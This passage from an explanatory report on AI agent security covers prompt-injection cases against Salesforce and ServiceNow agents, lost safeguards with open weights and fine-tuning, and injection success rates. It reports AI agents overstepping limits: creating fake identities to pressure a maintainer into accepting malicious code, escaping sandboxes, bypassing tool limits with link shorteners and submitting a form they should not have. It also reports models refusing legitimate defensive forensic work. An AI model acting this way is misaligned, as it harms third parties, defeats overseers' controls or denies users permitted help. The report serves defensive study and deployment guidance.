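Removing addresses from answers does not restrict the actions an agent takes through its tools. PromptArmor notes that these need other defences, such as a person's approval. Salesforce had begun adding approvals before Noma published. In two August 2025 notices in its *Security Advisories*, it made human confirmation the default for ten actions, including changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. It gave prompt injection as the reason and recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

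The second notice said Salesforce was applying the measure to all of Agentforce's standard actions, but none of the ten actions it named was for sending email. In 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, planted instructions in a lead form and got an Agentforce agent to email lead records, many at a time. Capsule named the finding PipeLeak.

Salesforce's first response was close to ServiceNow's. According to longform.social, it acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person's confirmation. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later said it had fixed the scenario and now required confirmation by default for agents' email actions. The fix mainly helped customers who had not known they needed to turn confirmation on.

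### Demonstrations and known harm

Costello and Noma each attacked test systems they had set up themselves, and neither reported an attack on a real customer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products at MIT, describes AppOmni's work as "risk research, not an incident report". It also found no published safety evaluations or outside testing for ServiceNow's agents, so customers have little else by which to judge the risk.

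Headlines have blurred the distinction between a vulnerability and a breach. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* sounds like the report of a breach, but Noma demonstrated that one was possible. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) also refers to leaks in its title, but its AI-generated summary describes vulnerabilities that Capsule had discovered.

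The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since either attack could be hard to notice. In the ForcedLeak test, the employee's browser sent the data out in what looked like a routine image request. But the planted text would remain in the lead, and Noma advised customers to search their old submissions for it.

AppOmni and Noma also had something to sell. On 19 November 2025 AppOmni (2025) announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for this kind of attack, and Costello recommends it in his report. Noma ends its report by inviting readers to contact the company for help. But ServiceNow's customers can follow most of Costello's advice without buying anything, because it concerns settings they already have.

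### Clearer documentation or a stricter platform

ServiceNow has a reasonable case for leaving the choice to customers. It can't know which agents a company needs to work together, and an agent that can hand over part of a task is more useful than one that can't. Stricter access can also break things in ways that are hard to foresee. A ServiceNow agent fails if the user lacks access to any component assigned to it, even one the task doesn't need, so an upgrade that closed every open access list could suddenly stop a company's help desk from working.

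Snyder makes a similar argument about Guardian, writing that ServiceNow wants to give customers "choice and flexibility" and that they should test it with a small group first because a classifier sometimes blocks harmless text. Costello's findings also partly support ServiceNow. He writes that controllable settings made the whole attack possible, and that secure settings sometimes protect better than safeguards written into an agent's prompt. Clearer documentation therefore directs customers to controls that work.

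Salesforce's remedy also protects customers who never read the documentation, and it doesn't depend on recognising a hostile message. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He recommends removing one of the three things an attacker needs to steal data this way: private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send the data out. He says the last is generally the easiest to remove. Salesforce's list blocks one route for sending data out.

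Flexibility is a good reason to let customers change a setting, but a weaker reason to make the permissive option the default. When a default is too strict, an agent stops working, someone complains, and an administrator grants the access it needs, whereas an agent with too much access appears to work normally until someone exploits it. Existing customers are a harder case because their agents already depend on the old settings. ServiceNow's decision to warn them and let them opt in is defensible, though it leaves those who ignore the warnings exposed.

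Copying Salesforce's fix would not have been enough for ServiceNow, because in Costello's main test the data moved from one ticket to another without leaving the platform, and an agent that can't write to tickets is not much use on a help desk. A comparable change would be to keep agents from finding one another until an administrator allows it, and to require approval by default when they send email or change someone's role. In ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, as it stood in September 2026, the customer still chose the supervision for each tool.

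Salesforce's remedy also leaves customers with some work, because they now maintain part of the list. PromptArmor warns them against broad entries that admit sites where anyone can post. Yet Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the instructions for a newer assistant, gives as its example the address of Google Docs, where outsiders can publish documents as easily as employees can. A customer who adds a small supplier's domain will also have to notice if the supplier lets it lapse.

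## Safeguards that do not come along with the model

Suppose that, to save money, Ines's company replaces Microsoft 365 Copilot with its own assistant, which runs on a model rented from a vendor and has much the same chat window. Copilot checked Ines's permissions before showing her a file. That check was part of Microsoft's product and doesn't come with the rented model, so the company has to build its own.

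A deployer can lose other safeguards in the same move. It might use a model through the vendor's chat product, the vendor's API or another company's cloud. It might also download the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) or use a fine-tuned copy, which someone has trained further on their own examples.

| How the deployer gets the model | Trained refusals | Vendor's system prompt | Filters | Account monitoring |
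|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's chat product | Yes | Yes | The vendor's | By the vendor |
| Vendor's API | Yes | No | The vendor's | By the vendor |
| Same model on another cloud | Yes | No | The cloud company's, the vendor's or both | Depends on whose terms apply |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, but anyone running the model can remove them | No | None until the deployer adds some | None |
| Fine-tuned copy | Often weaker | No | Depends on where the copy runs | Depends on where the copy runs |

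The vendor monitors accounts for misuse and can suspend a customer. This monitoring is meant to catch things like fraud or hacking, so it would be unlikely to detect Ines learning what Marek earns.

### From the chat product to another company's cloud

Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with instructions from Anthropic. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually, and that updates to them do not apply to the API. A manager who tries awkward questions in the app is therefore testing the model with Anthropic's instructions, while developers at the same company who use the API will get the model without them. Copying the instructions would not fully remove this difference, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it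 uses in some chats with web search turned off.

Developers who use the API normally write their own system prompt, so losing the vendor's is not a serious problem. Deployers go wrong when they treat a test of one product as evidence about another.

Filters vary more between routes. On Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that offers models from many vendors, Microsoft turns on filters by default for all models except audio ones. The filters cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection by users, and customers can adjust them for each deployment. Customers who want full control over the filters on OpenAI's models must apply for it, but Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers" and says it is not currently possible to become one. For models that customers deploy from its catalogue through a serverless API, Microsoft describes default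 filters for four categories of harm, which do not include prompt injection. A deployer that relies on injection detection should test whether it is on.

Claude is a more complicated case, because Anthropic operates the service even when it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the content it retains there includes anything its safety systems have flagged for review, so Anthropic's monitoring still applies on Microsoft's cloud. A reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum says that Anthropic's terms govern screening for harmful content, while Microsoft manages the address to which customers send their requests. That appears to conflict with Microsoft's statement that its own default filters cover every model except audio ones. A customer could reasonably expect either one set of filters or two, depending on which page they read.

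### What OpenAI's open weights leave out

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company can use it on its own hardware with no vendor involved. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some businesses will have to add safeguards "to replicate the system-level protections" in OpenAI's API and products. OpenAI says it calls the document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety.

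The trained refusals did come with the models. In OpenAI's standard tests of requests for forbidden content, both models generally scored within one or two percentage points of o4-mini, which OpenAI hosted at the time. They also resisted known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, about as well as o4-mini did.

They were worse than o4-mini at following a system prompt when the user tried to override it. One of OpenAI's tests comes close to using the prompt as an access control. The system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to make it say so anyway. The larger model failed in 22% of cases and the smaller one in 36%, compared with 8% for o4-mini. In another test, users extracted the system prompt from the larger model in 17% of cases and from o4-mini in fewer than 1%. But the larger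 model never revealed a password that the developer had told it to protect, whereas o4-mini revealed it about one time in twenty.

OpenAI concludes that a developer using gpt-oss may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. If a company moved its assistant from o4-mini to gpt-oss and kept the same rule about colleagues' salaries, the rule would probably fail more often. Even on the hosted model, an 8% failure rate would be far too high for a payroll database.

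OpenAI chose not to train the models to avoid "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, because such training can teach a model to hide its thinking while still misbehaving. As a result, the reasoning may contain language that OpenAI's safety policies would not allow in an answer. OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users. Developers skip this step if their chat window displays everything the model writes.

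Downloading a model's weights also changes who can repair a fault. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers had to do nothing. OpenAI states that after releasing gpt-oss publicly, it cannot add protections to copies in use or revoke anyone's access. In return, the deployer gets a model that stays the same until they change it, whereas a hosted model's behaviour can change from one version to the next.

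### Newer open-weight models

Some later releases came with less information about safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and notes that Z.ai had reported no test results of its own for safeguards or agent security. A deployer comparing it with gpt-oss would have had OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss but no comparable figures from Z.ai.

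CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyberattack requests that stated a malicious purpose. But when no such purpose was stated, it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing in its own set of risky cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two evaluations of GLM-5.2 are compatible if the model reacts mainly to openly hostile wording, as CAISI's results suggest.

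Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, was no more restrictive. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests.

CAISI (2026) warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, whatever the model refuses on release. The vendor's last chance to act is before it publishes the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

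Some deployers may not know that they have made this choice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese models that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee was arguing for an American alternative, so it had reason to stress the danger. Still, a company that buys a finished assistant often cannot easily see whose weights it uses or which filters the supplier has added.

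### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Companies fine-tune models to teach them a house style or a specialised task. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned 138 copies of eight open-weight chat models on only harmless data and tested how often each copy complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the copies.

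In one example, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. A copy trained further on a general collection of everyday instructions and answers started to provide a plan, while another copy, trained on maths problems, still refused.

Fine-tuning on general instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 copies of seven models, even with a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model unchanged. The same method mostly left refusals intact when the training data was maths problems or medical exam questions, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. Retraining the whole model weakened refusals more. Two models that had complied with at most about 3% of harmful requests then complied with between 41% and 84%.

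Cao and colleagues chose the mix of data and training methods, so their figure of 84 in 138 does not estimate how many companies' models are affected. A customer-service model trained on sample conversations is probably more like the models trained on the general collections than those trained on maths problems, but they didn't test one.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after training on the same maths problems, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in training and in how each team measured safety could explain the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a method for preserving refusals, which looks better when ordinary fine-tuning does badly. Whatever the explanation, a deployer can't predict the effect from the type of data well enough to skip the test, even when the data are harmless and narrow.

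Testing a single copy isn't enough either. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run with the same model and data, changing only the random starting conditions. Compliance with harmful requests typically varied by 5 points among the three copies, and in one case by 26. A company that retrains its model every month on the same kind of data would have to test each new version. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, the change also came early, with 9 points of the eventual 22-point rise in compliance occurring in the first eighth of the training.

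Copies with weakened refusals still contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal state of each original model and applied it, unchanged, to the copies. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the copies with weakened refusals. The connection between this information and refusing had weakened. Developers trying to repair such a model would need to restore that connection, and teaching it again what counts as harmful might achieve little.

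These experiments measured refusals of requests that almost any vendor would forbid. They did not test whether a model keeps one employee's salary secret from another, so the size of the effect on that behavior is unknown. A permission check on the personnel database would work as before.

### How often agents followed planted instructions

A deployer that changes models also changes how easily an outsider can manipulate its agent. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. R1-0528 also answered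 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The comparison therefore deserves a close look, but CAISI's later work makes simple favouritism less likely. Its published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 included no hijacking results. When it reported on hijacking again in July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2 did well.

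For that test, CAISI put malicious instructions into emails, calendar events and documents. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. These attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way, but it better indicates how a model would fare against a determined attacker, who would not stop at published attacks.

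CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' filters switched on, and the open-weight models without any, because that is how each would reach a typical user. The results therefore compare two ways of deploying a model as much as the models themselves. That comparison is useful to a company choosing between a rented American model and a free Chinese one on its own servers. The results don't show how GLM-5.2 would perform with good filters, and CAISI cautions that Z.ai's hosted version might give different results.

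The twelvefold difference from 2025 no longer describes Chinese or open-weight models in general. It still shows that two models can look interchangeable in a demonstration but differ greatly in how often they follow instructions in a stranger's email. The centre has since changed its name, and appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

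### Whose policy the defaults follow

A deployer that keeps every default still gets protection designed around the vendor's rules. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, a paper from IBM Research, argue that vendors train models and filters to follow the vendors' own general principles. Those principles are often vague, and the companies using the models have no control over them. A travel company, a personnel department and a children's app need different answers to the same question. A business may also want its assistant to say nothing about competitors, which no vendor would consider a safety matter.

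The complaint that deployers have too little control over built-in safeguards is more convincing for trained refusals than for filters, since Microsoft's customers can adjust many of their filters. But a filter for violence, even an adjustable one, can't be set to block mentions of competitors.

IBM's remedy is a file in which lawyers and developers specify what an answer may and may not contain, how the model should decline, and what error the software should raise when an answer breaks the rules. Other tools can use the file to generate training examples and tests, or give it to a second model that checks answers as they appear. Baracaldo and colleagues distinguish this from traditional access control because the file describes content rather than who may see it. A company that writes its own policy therefore gets an advisory safeguard that better fits its needs, but it still has to control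 who can access the data.

Poorly fitting safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, needed to analyse data from an attack by a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology. Leading American models declined the task because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that such restrictions will push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

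Like an assistant that cannot tell Ines from the payroll manager, the American models could not tell who was using them, but a vendor can resolve this through its accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026 list two new models with the same capabilities. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, for example through its Cyber Verification Program. This is access control in the proper sense, and it works only while the vendor runs the model.

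Defaults are still useful. Baracaldo and colleagues themselves call them "good first lines of defense", and the case for them is strongest for small deployers. A lone developer is unlikely to have a lawyer to write a content policy or the time to build a test set. Without any setup, default filters address harmful content, one of the main worries of the independent developers interviewed in China. Many organisations on Amazon Bedrock had not set up its optional Guardrails, so Microsoft's decision to turn its filters on by default probably protects customers who would never have configured any.

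A small deployer can therefore reasonably accept a vendor's general policy on offensive or dangerous content, since it probably wants much the same policy itself. It can't rely on that policy to control access to its customers' records. A small deployer also has the most to lose from switching to downloaded weights to save money, because the vendor's filters and monitoring, which it never had to think about, would stop, and it may have nobody to notice.

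## How reliable a built-in safeguard can be

Trained refusals and filters have improved with most new models, so a deployer might expect one of them to become good enough to replace access controls, whose permissions are tedious to keep correct. If an assistant always declined Ines's question about Marek's salary and always answered the payroll manager's, Ines's company might see no need for a permission check on the database. The safeguard would have to be perfect, or wrong so rarely that the company could ignore the risk.

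### When a filter can be perfect

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a perfect filter on a model's output can exist. They treat the model as a generator that turns a prompt and some random choices into a string of text. A policy is the set of strings the model must not deliver. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always finishes by blocking the output or passing it.

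A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The second condition is needed because a guard that blocks everything would meet the first. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for every string and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem is that if the generator can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

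An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard, which proves half of the result. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a string w. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the generator produces w. The search must end because the generator can produce every string. They then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict is the answer. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does an exact guard.

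Every guard for an undecidable policy errs on infinitely many strings. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could list those strings with the correct verdicts and make the guard exact, but no program can decide such a policy correctly for every string. Using a second language model as the guard doesn't help, because it is also a program.

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, since a program can scan the output for each phrase. A ban on programs that would delete a database when run is undecidable. For any program P, someone could write a longer program that simulates P and then deletes the database if P finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether the longer program deletes the database could also tell whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

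Watching the program as it runs is easier. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every deletion without blocking anything else, if it checks each action before it happens and has deletion on its list of harmful actions. A hosting company that rejects delete commands is in this position because it only has to recognise the command. But the advantage disappears when the harm lies in what text means or does, because the monitor must then judge the text before delivering it.

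The theorem rules out a general promise of perfect enforcement for every policy, but it doesn't show that filters work badly. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user ever sees. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as anyone likes, although engineers may have no practical way to find it. A real assistant also has a maximum answer length, so it has only finitely many possible answers, and a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous list.

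The filter can't protect Marek's salary because it has no information about who is reading. Undecidability isn't the reason here either, since a rule that takes the reader's identity into account is easy to decide.

### How small errors add up

Few deployers need perfection, so the error rate matters more to them. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

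1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99.5% of attacks, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. An attacker who emailed 1,000 employees would therefore almost certainly get through to at least one employee's assistant. To keep the risk from 1,000 attempts down to 1%, the filter would have to fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

An average over all users can hide this. Amer and colleagues let α be the probability that an attacker is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that this attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of the hostile uses succeed and each leak costs £200,000, the filter lets an attack through in only 0.005% of all uses, but the company loses an average of £10 per use.

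Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time. The Decoder also reports the success rates after 10 and 100 attempts, which are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent.

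| Attempts | Chance of a success if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some attacks work easily in some situations and hardly ever in others, so repeating an attack where it rarely works adds little. Test results that Anthropic published in February 2026 show the same pattern more strongly. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level.

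With safeguards switched on, the figure for 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. That is an improvement, but it also shows why a deployer can't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to get their combined rate. Two filters that each missed 5% of attacks would both miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time if their failures were independent, but filters that read the same text are likely to share some blind spots.

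Assuming independence can also make the risk look too small. Studies have generally found that defences work much less well against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure, than against a fixed list of known attacks. And because many companies use the same model, an email that misleads one company's assistant may well mislead the others, so a vendor's customers could go months without trouble and then all have it in the same week.

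### Prompt injection results in 2026

Vendors now publish how often prompt injection succeeds against their models, and the rates have fallen quickly. In a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in a July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and risks). The Decoder also reports that when Opus 5 worked as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios.

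These results are better than the 0.5% per attempt in the calculation above. If the 15 attempts had been independent, a 2.0% total success rate would mean about 0.13% per attempt. A thousand attempts at that rate would still have a 74% chance of at least one success, though the true figure is probably lower because attempts tend to fail together. In the browser test, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might encounter, an attack that worked in about 2% of cases could still have failed in all of them.

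The rates also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker got past Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Professional testers who attacked the model in a browser succeeded far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found few failures when the attack came directly through the chat, and more when it came through tools and outside content. A deployer whose assistant reads customers' emails should look for the result on outside content, even if the vendor advertises the one for chat.

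In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covered. These tests don't cover Ines's case, because she asks her question openly and from her own account. A model that ignores every instruction hidden in an email could still tell her what Marek earns.

Despite this progress, David C's December 2025 warning for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated may still hold. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check the authority of whoever is really asking. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", with no equivalent repair, because it doesn't separate instructions from data. An attacker can also reword an attack endlessly, so David C is wary of filters that look for known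 phrases and of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

David C argues from how current models work and does not prove that a fix is impossible. Neither do Amer and colleagues. Their theorem covers an idealised, perfectly obedient reader, and they point out that being vulnerable to prompt injection is not the same thing. A low attack success rate is still compatible with David C's warning, because a model can become much harder to mislead without gaining a boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes.

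The advice for deployers is the same at 5% as at 0.1%. David C suggests that a language model may not be suitable for the job if a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited what the system can do. Logging also helps, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works.

David C's larger worry is that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection attacks on databases. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches.

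### Newer versions behave differently

Anthropic's results for November 2026 include a test that resembles the PocketOS incident. Testers weakened a sandbox so that the model could reach credentials and files outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, from June. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the new model was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

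An agent that uses a stray token in 3.1% of such cases is much safer to employ than one that uses it in two out of five. But 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, and a company can avoid that remaining risk by removing the token.

The drop was an improvement, but it also shows how much a deployer's protection can change when the vendor replaces a model. In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its agent tests, which it ran without the extra safeguards it uses in live products. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 was better than Opus 5 at handling requests about biological weapons but worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations. A company that had tested the older model for any of these would need to test again.

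Even the version number may not be enough to identify what a test covered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

OpenAI reported an even bigger change between two of its models. According to the software-security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Outside evaluators nevertheless saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on open-source projects. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not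 establish reliability across settings".

### What permissions cannot express

Permissions have a different weakness, because they can't express what a person wants done. In its guide for heads of security, OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The service is an approved vendor and the price is within the agent's limit, so the payment would go through. But renewing commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

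An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent can infer that renewing would be useful but fail to detect that renewal needs approval. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

The payment system could enforce some of this. If every payment needed the number of an approved purchase order, a renewal without one would fail. But the service might bill its renewals against last year's order, which would pass the check. Someone could add a rule for that too, but only once they had thought of it. The best argument for relying partly on a model's judgement is that it can cover cases nobody has thought of.

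The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in July 2026 that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents built on seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but in ten of the runs agents used it to take a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

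In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says the outcome in several cases depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

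No agent broke out of the sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls what happened an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to act outside its task. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

These runs provide little evidence of how often an ordinary business assistant would behave this way. AISI had turned off the vendors' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did for such tests. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

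This case offers some support to those who favour permissions and to those who favour model judgement. Narrower internet access would have prevented the attack on the project, and AISI is now building finer network controls. But the agents had a legitimate reason to download software, and many security tools are published on GitHub, which also hosted the project. A rule about which sites the agents could visit might therefore not have stopped them. A rule that allowed downloads and blocked posts would have stopped them, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

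Better judgement would also have prevented it, since deceiving a stranger was plainly not part of the exercise. AISI had left that judgement to the models. It had not told them to avoid social engineering because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) needed that instruction. Specialists in AI failures had therefore trusted a trained safeguard much as some deployers do.

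In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result then recorded on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Ignoring instructions injected by a third party is evidently a different skill from staying within a task. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.

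Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, though the effects of this and similar cases were minimal. Ordinary permissions do little to prevent this, because a website that accepts forms from the public will accept one from an agent. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Those limits were outside the model but had a gap, which a model that respected their purpose would not have used.

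In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for combining safeguards. They argue that no single check can establish that an agent's action is safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the caregiver's instructions before the robot sets off, but information that one room is closed for a clinical procedure may arrive only later. The software can check the safety of the robot's movements only while the robot is moving.

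If each of the three checks holds 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time, no matter how their failures are related. Adding checks covers more kinds of mistake, but the combination can't be more reliable than its weakest part. The calculation depends on trustworthy figures for each check, and Bensalem and colleagues regard estimating those figures from non-independent runs as an unsolved problem.

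Bhushan proposes building more of the intention into the permissions. An agent would receive short-lived credentials that become narrower each time it passes work to another program, and each action must be traceable to the person who authorised it. This should work well for tasks with clear limits, although somebody still has to state them.

The choice between permissions and the model's judgement therefore depends largely on whether the deployer can write the rule down beforehand. Ines's company knows exactly who may see Marek's salary, so it gains nothing by leaving that decision to a model, even one that is right 99.9% of the time. But no company can list every commitment that an invoice agent should refer to a person, so the model's judgement is useful there, and a better model is worth paying for. The company can still limit the cost of a mistake by letting the agent pay small invoices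 unsupervised and having the payment system hold larger ones for approval, even if the model would have been right about nearly all of them.

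## What vendors say their safeguards do

To decide which jobs it can leave to a model's judgement, Ines's company needs to know which of a vendor's safeguards will still work when that judgement is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a good deal about this. Most of their exact statements are in developer documentation and security guides, while announcements and introductory pages describe similar protections more broadly, with words such as "guardrails", "built in" and "block".

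### OpenAI's advice to heads of security

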